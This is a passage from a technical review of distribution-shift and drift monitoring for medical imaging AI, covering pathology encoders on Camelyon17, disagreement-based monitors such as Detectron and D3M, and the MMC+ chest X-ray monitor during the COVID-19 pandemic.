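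This is a reason to use a robust encoder to monitor disease, but the same encoder may be worse for monitoring acquisition. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) defines an invariant representation as one that has the same distribution in every environment. If the environments are laboratories, a perfectly invariant encoder makes a change of laboratory undetectable because, as proved earlier, a test on embeddings can detect only changes in what the encoder keeps.

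Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off directly, by comparing how often a shift test detects a new scanner before and after robustness fine-tuning, so it remains an inference. The indirect evidence is mixed. The correlation of −0.94 supports it. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) also supports it. The paper compared eight encoders on slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. The embeddings from PLIP, an encoder trained on pathology images from Twitter, clustered most strongly by hospital and were the worst for diagnosis, so PLIP might be the best of the eight for detecting a new scanner.

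In Bhat and colleagues' comparison of two breast tissue archives, however, CONCH and Phikon-v2 separated the archives almost equally well, even though they are near opposite ends of the robustness rankings. Differences in the tissue itself may explain part of this. But a robustness index measures the hospital signal relative to the biological one, so an encoder that represents biology strongly can score well even if it also encodes the hospital in detail.

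The loss of sensitivity would matter most when only some of the slides change. If 5% of them come from a new laboratory, the average shift falls from 3.4 standard deviations to 0.17, and even a test along the right direction needs several hundred independent images to detect it. A weaker signal would require more.

PLISM, the dataset Filiot and colleagues used, already contains the data for a direct measurement. It has neighbouring slices of the same tissue in 91 combinations of scanner and stain. One could replace a known share of the images with versions from another scanner, then count how often MMD detects the change with the original encoder and with the fine-tuned one. Until then, a hospital could run both versions of an encoder side by side, such as Phikon-v2 and its fine-tuned version, which are both public. An alarm from the original alone would suggest a change in acquisition, though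 it could also mean that the fine-tuned version missed a small change in disease.

### Comparing windows within one hospital

A hospital can also keep the laboratory's mark out of the comparison by drawing the reference set and the window from its own slides. If the mark adds a fixed vector $b$ to every embedding, it cancels exactly, because a Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference between two embeddings:

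$$(z+b)-(z'+b)=z-z'.$$

A company that monitors one model at ten hospitals would then run ten tests, each with its own reference set. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.005, and each window contains only one hospital's slides, so small changes take longer to detect. A hospital that has just started using the model has no reference set, and its slides may differ the most from the training data. It has to check the model on labelled local slides first.

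The hospital's mark can also change over time. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* lists new staining protocols and scanner upgrades among the causes of declining performance in deployed systems. A test within one hospital can detect these changes with less interference from other differences than a test that pools several hospitals. But it needs further information, such as the date of the upgrade, to distinguish them from a change in the patients.

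Embeddings can also reveal which slide a patch came from. Ebbert and Della Corte took 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, all from one Dutch hospital. With each of seven pathology encoders, a classifier identified a patch's slide 81% to 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. More than half of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide. Each slide came from a different patient, so some of this clustering reflects the patient's tissue rather than the slide's preparation.

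Patches from one slide are therefore far from independent, and a permutation test has to shuffle whole slides, or whole patients if some have several slides. Suppose a window has 500 patches, 50 from each of ten slides, and a fifth of the variance in the embeddings lies between slides. The average embedding is only as precise as an average over about 46 independent patches, because $500/(1+49\times 0.2) \approx 46$. Doubling the number of patches per slide raises this effective number to 48, while doubling the number of slides raises it to 93.

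## Two hospitals with large shifts and only one failing model

Slides differ so much between laboratories that a monitor can easily detect a switch to a new laboratory. The hospital mainly needs to know whether its model still works there. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied one tumour classifier to slides from two new hospitals and measured both the shift in its embeddings and the change in its performance. The shift was large at both hospitals, but the model failed at only one.

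### Shift and performance at sites 4 and 5

The classifier is PathGen-CLIP, a vision-language encoder trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and captions. Guan and Zhou kept it frozen and gave it no labelled examples. It compares each image with two short captions, one for tumour and one for normal tissue, and picks the closer caption.

The images are lymph-node patches from the five Dutch hospitals in Camelyon17, and half of them contain tumour. Sites 1 to 3, which share a scanner type, supply the reference set of 33,560 patches. Site 4 and site 5 each use a different scanner. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new site and computed four measures of their distance from the reference set. They divided each result by the average for batches drawn from the reference set itself:

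| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 25 | about 25 |
| Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| Domain classifier | about 2 | about 2 |
| Change in the model's AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC, is here the chance that a tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a normal one. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the embeddings in one set would have to move to match the other set. The Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations, so it gives extra weight to directions in which the reference embeddings barely vary. The domain classifier's score is an AUC divided by a baseline near 0.5, so it cannot go much above 2.

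None of the four measures identifies the failing site, and the Mahalanobis distance is twice as large at the site where the model did well. The figure of 25 also depends on the batch size, because the baseline consists of sampling noise. Smaller batches would have raised the baseline and made the same shift look smaller.

The 20 batches from a site give very similar results, but they are not independent. Two batches from site 4 share about 700 patches on average, and *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that supplied this version of Camelyon17, reports that all the site's patches come from ten slides. The variation between batches reflects only the random choice of patches. The study has two independent observations of the relation between shift and harm, one per hospital.

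### Directions that the prediction ignores

A large shift can be harmless because the prediction uses very little of the embedding. Let $z$ be an image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let $t_T$ and $t_N$ be the embeddings of the tumour and normal captions. With a fixed scaling factor $\alpha$, the model's probability of tumour is

$$p=\frac{e^{\alpha z\cdot t_T}}{e^{\alpha z\cdot t_T}+e^{\alpha z\cdot t_N}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha z\cdot w}},\qquad w=t_T-t_N.$$

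The image affects the prediction only through $z\cdot w$, its position along the direction $w$. The embedding has 512 dimensions, and movement in the 511 directions perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change any prediction. MMD and the other distances respond to movement in all 512. If a shift pointed in a random direction, typically only about 4% of its length ($1/\sqrt{512}$) would lie along $w$.

Take an example with two dimensions, and ignore the scaling to length 1. The first coordinate is the position along $w$, and the model calls a patch tumour if this coordinate is positive. Each set has two tumour patches and two normal ones:

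| | Tumour | Normal | Movement of the average | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (−1, 0), (−2, 0) | – | 100% | 1 |
| All patches move sideways | (1, 10), (2, 10) | (−1, 10), (−2, 10) | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| All patches move along $w$ | (2.5, 0), (3.5, 0) | (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 75% | 1 |
| The classes move together | (−0.25, 0), (0.75, 0) | (0.25, 0), (−0.75, 0) | 0 | 50% | 0.75 |

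The model's performance falls most in the last row, where the average embedding doesn't move, and is unharmed by the largest movement. MMD with a linear kernel would be zero in the last row. A Gaussian kernel could detect the change because the patches now lie closer together, but it would respond far more strongly to the harmless sideways movement.

Moving every patch equally along $w$, as in the third row, cannot lower the AUC because the patches keep their order. It does lower accuracy, but a new decision threshold would fix that. The AUC at site 4 fell by about 0.25, so the shift there must have changed the order of the patches, as in the last row. This is consistent with Guan and Zhou's plots, where the predicted probabilities for tumour and normal patches overlap around 0.5 at site 4 but remain well separated at site 5.

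The model's predictions became more confident at site 5, though, so the shift there was partly along $w$. Guan and Zhou did not report how much of each shift lay along $w$, but they could measure it from the embeddings they stored.

Other classifiers also leave many embedding directions unused. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) give the example of an ImageNet ResNet-50, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from an embedding of 2,048 numbers. At least 1,048 directions have no effect on any score, and one more raises all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zöngür and colleagues found that the directions with little or no effect on the prediction worked better than the full embedding for recognising images very unlike the training data. A monitor can therefore detect unfamiliar images well because it uses information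 that has no role in the prediction.

An unchanged prediction can still be wrong, for example when the model classifies a new disease as healthy tissue. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) explains that monitors that use only a classifier's outputs cannot distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the two differ only in feature directions that the classifier ignores.

Guan and Zhou tested the monitored model's own embeddings, so a hospital that does the same knows the direction $w$ and can check it separately. A hospital that uses a separate encoder has no known direction to check, because the monitored model may rely on an unidentified combination of the encoder's numbers or on something the encoder does not record.

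### Other models on the same slides

Site 5 was the harder of the two for other models. In *WILDS*, ten DenseNets (a standard image network) trained from scratch on the first three hospitals averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training slides, 84.9% at site 4 and 70.3% at site 5. *WILDS* used site 5 as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

They used site 4 to decide when to stop training, which favours that site. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) avoided this by choosing its DenseNet using only the training hospitals, and accuracy was still higher at site 4 (78.7%) than at site 5 (67.3%). The site 5 patches are not simply harder to classify, since adding one of the site's ten slides to the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%.

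The comparison with PathGen-CLIP is not exact, because the DenseNets' results are accuracies and PathGen-CLIP's is an AUC. A badly placed threshold could account for part of the DenseNets' drop in accuracy. Whatever the cause, a drop to about 70% is serious for a hospital that uses the model without adjusting it.

A shift test with a separate encoder doesn't use the hospital's model, so its result is the same whichever model the hospital has. The images from site 5 were harmful for the DenseNets but not for PathGen-CLIP, so no test on the images alone could have given the right answer for both. Accuracy at site 5 also varied among the DenseNets, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, although they differed only in the random seed used for training.

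### Alarm and harm in four combinations

A shift test can raise an alarm or stay silent, and the model's performance can fall or hold. There is some real evidence for each combination:

| | Performance falls | Performance holds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | PathGen-CLIP at site 4 | PathGen-CLIP at site 5 |
| Silence | A photograph classifier on newly collected test images | A model of death risk on later hospital records |

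The slanted sixes in MNIST are another example of a harmless shift that sets off an alarm. Such alarms take up staff time, and people may stop responding to them.

The most dangerous case is a harmful shift that the detector misses. The photograph classifier comes from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers later collected to resemble the original. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. With windows of 50 images and a false-alarm rate of 5%, MMD with a trained kernel detected the shift 5% of the time and a test based on the Mahalanobis distance detected it 4% of the time, no better than chance.

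This does not prove that the embeddings failed to capture the shift, since 50 images are few for detecting a subtle one. Another method Ginsberg and colleagues tried on the same data detected the shift 39% of the time with 50 images and 99% with 500. The MMD test also trained its kernel for each comparison instead of using a frozen encoder.

A test that uses a separate encoder can miss a harmful shift even with larger windows. Suppose each patch has a structure value $c$, which is 1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue, and a stain value $s$, which is 0 in the reference set. The monitored model classifies a patch as tumour if $c+s>0$, and the encoder records only $c$. A new laboratory uses a paler stain, with $s=-2$. The model now misses every tumour, because $1-2$ is negative. The encoder's embeddings are the same as before, so the test raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate.

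This might happen in practice if a hospital monitored one of the *WILDS* DenseNets with an encoder fine-tuned to ignore differences between laboratories. According to *WILDS*, staining is the main source of variation in the dataset, so the encoder would discard much of what causes the DenseNets to fail. Current robust encoders still reveal a change that affects every slide, so this is most likely when only some of the slides change.

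In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later half-years. Their monitor, which is based on disagreement between predictions, raised few alarms over that period, while rival methods raised more.

### Confidence as a warning sign

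Guan and Zhou propose to supplement shift tests with a measure of the model's confidence. For $n$ patches with tumour probabilities $p_i$, their *confidence-based degradation index* is

$$\mathrm{CDI}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-0.5\rvert.$$

A patch with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.6 to the average, and one with 0.53 contributes 0.06. Compared with the reference set, the index fell by 0.05–0.06 at site 4 and rose by 0.09–0.12 at site 5. A second version, based on entropy, moved in the same directions.

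The index had the right sign at both sites, whereas the shift scores have no sign. But an index with a random sign would also have matched both sites one time in four. Guan and Zhou also introduced their index after plotting the predicted probabilities at the same two sites, so the result is a hypothesis to test on other hospitals.

The size of the change in CDI was misleading. If the model's probabilities were calibrated, its accuracy would be $0.5+\mathrm{CDI}/2$, and the fall in CDI at site 4 would mean a loss of only about three percentage points. The model's AUC fell by 0.25, a far more serious decline, while its confidence fell only slightly. At site 5, where the model did not fail, CDI changed about twice as much.

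The index can stay the same even when a model starts making confident errors. Suppose a model gives tumour patches a probability of 0.95 and normal ones 0.05, so the index is 0.9. After a scanner change, it gives every patch 0.95. The index is still 0.9, but the model now misclassifies half of a balanced set.

The index can also fall when the model is working normally. PathGen-CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. Suppose the unscaled embeddings have length 1, and a new scanner adds to each a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to it and to $w$. Each embedding's length becomes $\sqrt2$, so scaling shrinks every $z\cdot w$ by 29%. A patch with a tumour probability of 0.88 drops to 0.80, and one with 0.12 rises to 0.20. The patches keep their order and predicted classes, but the index falls from 0.76 to 0.61, almost three times the fall at site 4.

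A hospital would also need an alarm threshold. Guan and Zhou treat any negative change as a sign of lost confidence, but about half of all windows would show one by chance even if nothing had changed. The hospital could instead draw many windows from its reference set and raise an alarm when a new window's index value falls within the lowest 5% of theirs.

### Disagreement between models

Confidence comes from one model, which may be confidently wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues instead ask whether other models that fit the training data equally well would give different answers on the new images. If they would, the training data do not settle what the answers should be. Their test, *Detectron*, works as follows:

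1. Start from a copy of the monitored model and train it further. It has to keep classifying the training data correctly, but should disagree with the original on as many window images as possible.
2. Set aside the images on which it disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Repeat this with up to five copies.
3. Compute the share of window images on which any copy disagreed.
4. Do the same with 100 windows of unshifted data. Raise an alarm if the share for the new window is above the 95th percentile of these.

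The training loss weights disagreement on each image in a window of $m$ images by $1/(m+1)$. Disagreeing on the whole window therefore counts for less than classifying one training image correctly, so a copy should disagree only where it can do so without misclassifying training images.

Detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5% were:

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Site 5, 10 patches | Site 5, 50 patches |
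|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Output-based test | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 74% | 10% | 13% |

The ordinary ensemble, a set of networks trained with different random seeds, missed the shift at site 5 almost entirely, although the monitored ResNet-18's accuracy there fell from 93% to 81%. Networks trained the same way may well make the same mistakes, so it matters that Detectron actively looks for disagreement.

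All the shifts in these experiments were harmful, so the high detection rates don't show that Detectron raises no alarm when a shift is benign. Ginsberg and colleagues define harm by disagreement between good models rather than by the deployed model's errors, so Detectron may still raise an alarm when the deployed model is right and the others are wrong.

The test can also miss harm if the models are too simple. When the true boundary between classes is curved but all the models are linear, they may make the same wrong predictions. Very flexible models can overfit. If the copies train for too long, they learn to disagree on every image, shifted or not, which makes the test useless. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early.

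Detectron needs the original training data and fresh training for every window, which is difficult for a hospital that bought its model. Nguyen and colleagues designed their monitor, D3M, to avoid both. It gives the model a last layer whose scores are random draws from a learned distribution. For each window, D3M draws many sets of predictions, finds the set that disagrees most with the model's average prediction, and compares this disagreement with values recorded on reference data. The model has to be trained with this layer, so a hospital can't simply add D3M to a finished model.

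D3M detected the shift in Camelyon17 89% of the time with 10 patches and 99% with 50. Its results on a small heart-disease dataset varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10%, but their table's figures for rival methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%, so the comparison appears to favour D3M. The hospital records are better evidence of D3M's value because they include a period with little harm. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other ages, its performance clearly fell, and D3M and its rivals all detected the shift.

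### Errors or novelty as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it identifies the model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. They base this argument on a perfect novelty detector, simulated using the known source of each image. They paired two networks with 27 test sets containing new kinds of object, altered images or deliberate attacks.

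Even this perfect detector missed errors, because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. It caught less than 93% of all errors in the typical case on the sets with new objects, and did worse on the other sets. It also rejected many correct answers. Brightening photographs by a factor of two lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would have discarded about four correct answers for each error it caught. Six real monitors also ranked differently when judged on detecting errors instead of novelty.

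This is a good standard for comparing monitors, and Guan and Zhou's results support it, but it doesn't show how to build one. A monitor needs examples of errors to learn which inputs cause them, and a new scanner may cause kinds of errors that nobody has seen yet. Guérin and colleagues also study single images, where mistakes on familiar inputs count against a novelty detector. A window test is instead meant for a hospital that has measured its model's normal error rate and wants to know whether that rate has risen.

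A shift alarm is still useful for deciding when to pay for labels. Suppose a model is normally 90% accurate, and after an alarm the hospital wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 70%. A pathologist labels 25 patches, each from a different patient, and the hospital withdraws the model if it got six or more wrong. This rule would catch the fall 81% of the time, and would wrongly withdraw the model about 3% of the time if its accuracy were still 90%. The alarm would have gone off at both of Guan and Zhou's new hospitals, and a small set of labels from each could have shown which one had the failing model.

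## Chest X-ray monitoring at Massachusetts General Hospital through the pandemic

A hospital that labels images only after an alarm needs a monitor that raises one when its model's accuracy may have changed. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues at Microsoft and Massachusetts General Hospital built such a monitor, called MMC+. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* describes their test of it on two years of chest X-rays that include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most studies of shift detection create the shift by resampling or altering images, but the shift in this test occurred during the hospital's ordinary work.

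The researchers divided the collection's 90,581 examinations of 60,062 adults by date. They trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from July to September 2019 to recognise nine findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and air around the lung (pneumothorax). The 14,936 images from October to December 2019 became the reference set, and the 78,181 images from January 2020 to the start of July 2021 stood in for deployment data. A large language model extracted the true labels from the radiologists' reports. MMC+ needs labels only for the reference period, and the researchers used the later labels to check it.

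### From an autoencoder to MedImageInsight

MMC+ grew out of an earlier system, *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022), which combined the data stored with each image (such as the scanner model and the patient's age), the monitored model's predictions, and the image's appearance. To summarise appearance, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them.

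MMC+ keeps the three kinds of information but replaces the autoencoder with MedImageInsight, an encoder from Microsoft. Merkow and colleagues made the change partly because an autoencoder needs training at every new site, and possibly again for every type of scan, whereas MedImageInsight works as downloaded. They also consider the autoencoder's 128 numbers too few to describe a medical image, and MedImageInsight returns 1,024. *MedImageInsight* (2024) reports that the encoder was trained on X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammograms, tissue slides, and skin and retinal images, together with text and labels.

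The researchers didn't compare the two encoders on the same X-rays, so the gain in sensitivity is an assumption. It is plausible because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images, which mainly requires recording large bright and dark areas. However, Roschewitz and colleagues found that encoders trained on labels were worse at detecting subtle shifts than self-supervised ones, and MedImageInsight was trained partly on labels.

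CheXstray had also been tested only on simulated shifts. In the main experiment, Soin and colleagues replaced a stream of Spanish X-rays, from a chosen date, with hard cases, meaning sick patients the model had scored low and healthy patients it had scored high. The monitor's score closely tracked the fall in AUROC. This result is partly circular because choosing images by the model's scores changes the distribution of those scores, which the monitor measures. The team had also tuned the monitor on windows containing hard cases chosen in a similar way.

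### How MMC+ is calculated

Each day, the monitor compares a window of X-rays from the past 30 days, about 4,300 images on average, with the reference set. The comparison covers 19 components: 17 stored attributes, the embedding, and the model's nine predictions taken together.

**Distance.** For categories, such as the scanner model, MMC+ uses the Hellinger distance. If category $k$ has a share $p_k$ in the reference set and $q_k$ in the window, it is

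$$H=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}.$$

$H$ is 0 when each category has the same share in both sets and 1 when the sets have no category in common. If one of two categories grows from 20% to 40%, $H$ is 0.16. CheXstray instead used a chi-squared statistic, which is undefined when the window contains a scanner that the reference set lacks, as can happen after a hospital buys a new one.

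For continuous values, CheXstray used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, while MMC+ uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far values move. If the tube voltage of every X-ray changed from exactly 110 kV to 111 kV, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be 1, its maximum, just as it would if the voltage had doubled. The Wasserstein distance would be 1 kV. It also handles all 1,024 numbers of the embedding at once, so it can detect a change in how they vary together.

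**Subtraction.** Two random samples from one distribution still differ a little. The software therefore draws two random sets $U$ and $V$ from the reference set, each as large as the window $W$, and computes

$$D(U,W)-D(U,V).$$

It repeats this 20 times, takes the average as the estimate, and reports the lowest and highest values as a range of uncertainty.

The subtraction matters most for the embedding. If embeddings varied independently in 1,024 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, two random images would be about 45 apart, and even the best matching between two samples of a few thousand would leave matched images roughly 40 apart. Moving every embedding in the window by 5 would increase that distance by only about 0.3. Real embeddings vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the problem is milder.

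Distances in kilovolts and distances between embeddings are on different scales. To normalize them, the researchers slid a 30-day window through the reference period, compared the data in each window with the rest of the reference set, and recorded the mean $\zeta_c$ and standard deviation $\eta_c$ of the distance for each component $c$.

**Weights.** For the same windows, they correlated each component's distance with the model's AUROC. The absolute value of this correlation is the component's weight $\alpha_c$. With $\psi_c$ for today's distance after the subtraction, the result is

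$$\mathrm{MMC}{+}=\sum_c\alpha_c\,\frac{\psi_c-\zeta_c}{\eta_c}.$$

A value near zero is normal for the autumn of 2019. If every weight were 0.6, a value of 10 could mean that all 19 components were 0.9 standard deviations above their usual distance, or that one was 17 above and the rest were normal. One change can also count several times. For example, an increase in portable X-rays would probably change the scanner model, examination code, exposure and hospital location together.

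The weighting is the least convincing step. The reference period yields about 60 daily windows, but they overlap so much that they contain little more information than three separate months. With three independent months, a component unrelated to AUROC would get an average weight of 0.64 by chance. A related problem is that a reference period contains only good performance. Soin and colleagues had added hard cases for this reason, but MMC+ uses only the reference windows. A component that hardly varied that autumn therefore could not get a meaningful weight, even if it would matter later.

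### The jump in March 2020

MMC+ was steady in January and February 2020, then rose steeply in mid-March, days after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March. It then fluctuated but stayed above its earlier level. The embedding, the predictions and the stored attributes all showed the jump, so the hospital could have detected it without an encoder. For instance, portable X-rays made up 28% of the reference set and 51% of the later images.

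The effect on the model was harder to anticipate. Merkow and colleagues counted how often the AUROC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average:

| Finding | Windows in range, MMC+ below 10 | Windows in range, MMC+ 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 90.7% | 38.5% |
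| Pleural other | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Edema | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Support devices | 100% | 83.6% |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 88.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

AUROC could leave its reference range by rising as well as by falling. It fell sharply for cardiomegaly and stayed low, but improved for lung opacity from May 2020 and rose slightly for atelectasis and pneumonia. The AUROC for pneumothorax stayed in range throughout because it had varied so much in the reference period that the range was very wide. The researchers conclude that a high MMC+ is a sensitive but not a specific sign of a change in performance, and recommend treating it as a reason for an audit. It can hardly justify more than that, because distances have no sign and taking the absolute value of each correlation discards its direction.

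They also describe low MMC+ values as a sign of stable performance, which the table supports less well. Cardiomegaly was out of range in 29% of the windows with MMC+ below 10. The standard deviations come from the same few overlapping months as the weights, so the normal ranges may be too narrow.

Scoring two parts of the hospital separately revealed a difference that a single hospital-wide score would have hidden. The emergency room's score jumped, as the overall score did. In an operating room at the outpatient centre, the number of X-rays fell and the score's range of uncertainty widened. No images then arrived for 50 days, and afterwards the score showed no lasting shift.

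### Front-to-back X-rays and the size of the heart

A change in X-ray projection, one of the stored attributes, may explain the drop in cardiomegaly performance, which the rise in the embedding distance did not explain. Front-to-back projections, in which the beam enters through the chest and the detector is behind the back, rose from under 20% of the images before the pandemic to over 40% by mid-2020.

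The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in a front-to-back picture it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. If the X-ray source is 180 cm from the detector and the heart is 5 cm from the detector, as in an ordinary back-to-front picture, the shadow is $180/175$ times the heart's width, or 3% too wide. If a portable machine takes the picture front-to-back, with the source 100 cm from the detector and the heart 15 cm from it, the shadow is $100/85$ times the heart's width, or 18% too wide. If all pictures were front-to-back, every heart would look larger and the ranking of patients could stay much the same. A mixture of the two projections is worse for the AUROC, because a healthy heart in a front-to-back picture can look as large as a diseased one in a back-to-front picture.

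This is a likely explanation, but the timing doesn't quite fit. Merkow and colleagues date the change in projection to around June 2020, while most of the changes in performance began in mid-March. The records may also have been incomplete. Portable X-rays are normally front-to-back, yet 28% of the reference images were portable and fewer than 20% had a front-to-back label, so part of the later rise in that label could reflect better record-keeping. Computing the AUROC separately for each projection would test the explanation. If the change in mixture caused the change in performance, the model should have done about as well as before on each projection.

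The true labels could have shifted too. They come from radiologists' reports, and radiologists who know that front-to-back X-rays make the heart look larger may describe its size more cautiously.

### The threshold of 10

The researchers chose the threshold of 10 after looking at the same data they used to show how well it works. The percentages in the table are consistent with 97 daily windows below 10 and 452 above. Because the windows overlap, those 97 are equivalent to only about three separate months. MMC+ was low before the pandemic and high after it, so the table mostly compares the two periods, and any threshold between the two periods' usual values would have given a similar table. The data effectively contain one large shift, so they cannot show what an MMC+ value of 6 or 15 would mean during a more ordinary year.

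Merkow and colleagues leave the choice of alarm threshold to future work. A hospital could set the threshold from its reference period, for example just above the highest value there, and then count the alarms over a later period with labels. A fairer test of the figure of 10 would be to apply it unchanged at another hospital. It may well fail there, because it depends on the number of components and on how much each varied during one autumn in Boston.

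### Distances and p-values

For comparison, the researchers ran an MMD test on the MedImageInsight embeddings joined to the model's predictions, and plotted its p-value over time. The curve was volatile and hard to interpret. They attribute this to the large windows, which make trivial differences statistically significant, and prefer a distance with a range of uncertainty.

A distance is easier to read on a chart than a p-value. Even with no shift, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a plot of p-values fluctuates widely. The result isn't a reason to avoid MMD, though, because the hospital could plot MMD² itself. A permutation test also has a known false-alarm rate, which MMC+ lacks.

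MMC+ also depends on sample size. Like Guan and Zhou's distances, it is scaled by a baseline that includes sampling noise, so a hospital with more X-rays would get a higher MMC+ for the same shift.

The 2026 revision of *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* presents MMC+ as a modular framework that can combine statistical tests as well as distances, so the system no longer has a built-in preference for distances. The revision also links to public code.

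### Resetting the reference set

After March 2020, MMC+ stayed high for more than a year, so a monitor with a threshold of 10 couldn't warn of the next change. Merkow and colleagues therefore tried a reset on 1 January 2021. They made October to December 2020 the new reference period and recalculated the normalization and the weights, which requires labels for those months. The score returned to its normal range.

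They write that the reset restores the model's stability, but it changes only the monitor. The cardiomegaly AUROC stayed low throughout the period, so the new zero point included a model that was bad at recognising enlarged hearts. The procedure they recommend is safer than the one they simulated because it audits the model with labelled images, and repairs it if necessary, before resetting the monitor.

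Frequent resets can also hide a slow shift. If the score rose by 3 every quarter and the hospital reset it each time, it would never come near 10, however much the images had changed over several years. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the original reference set and running a second comparison against it.

### The same pandemic in Ontario

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a group of three hospitals near Toronto. Their monitor combined an autoencoder's embedding with a classifier's predictions for 14 findings and applied an MMD test. It detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

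Their reference set moved with time. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving 30 days between the two. With this method, the drift score rises when the images change and falls once the reference set reflects the change, whereas the MMC+ score stays high for as long as the images differ from those of 2019. A moving reference set suits a hospital that wants to know when something changed, but it can't show whether the model is still receiving images like those it was checked on.

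The stable average could hide a large change in performance on a single finding. If the AUROC for one of 14 findings falls by 0.14 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average measures changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings changed more. An average would also have hidden much of the change in cardiomegaly at Massachusetts General.

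In simulations with 4,000 images on each side, replacing 5% of the window with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the autoencoder-based monitor to raise an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Kore and colleagues found this puzzling. Group size explains part of the difference, since the young are 6% of all patients and the old 62%. Replacing a share $e$ of the window with members of a group that makes up a share $s$ of all patients changes the group's share by $e(1-s)$, which is 4.7 percentage points for the young and 11.4 for the old. Because the old still needed the larger change, the monitor must place young adults further from other patients than it places the old, by at least a factor of four in squared distance.

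The monitor was poor at detecting a change in the share of men. With a window of 500 images, even replacing half of them with X-rays of men left the p-value above 0.1. With 4,000 images, the monitor raised an alarm only when 40% were replaced, which would increase the share of men by 20 percentage points if about half the patients were men to begin with. Roschewitz and colleagues' self-supervised ImageNet encoder detected a 26-point change every time with 1,000 X-rays. The datasets differ, but this result is a better reason to replace the autoencoder than the argument about site-specific training, because Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder pretrained on four public collections and didn't retrain it.

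They also describe a use for shift alarms when labels are available. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for men and 80% for women, and the hospital audits it every month on 90 men and 10 women to match its usual patient mix. The measured accuracy is 93.5%. If the patient mix reverses, the true accuracy drops to 81.5%, but an audit with the old proportions still gives 93.5%. An alarm that the inputs had shifted would prompt the hospital to draw a new audit sample.

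### Embeddings or predictions as the warning sign

MMC+ merges embeddings and predictions into one score, so it can't show which of them gives the better warning. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested them separately on two DenseNet-121 chest X-ray classifiers. They altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or changing the contrast, and compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. MMD on the classifier's own embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and MMD on its outputs in 52%. When they moved the embeddings only in directions that affect none of the outputs, the embedding test raised an alarm all six times and the output test never did.

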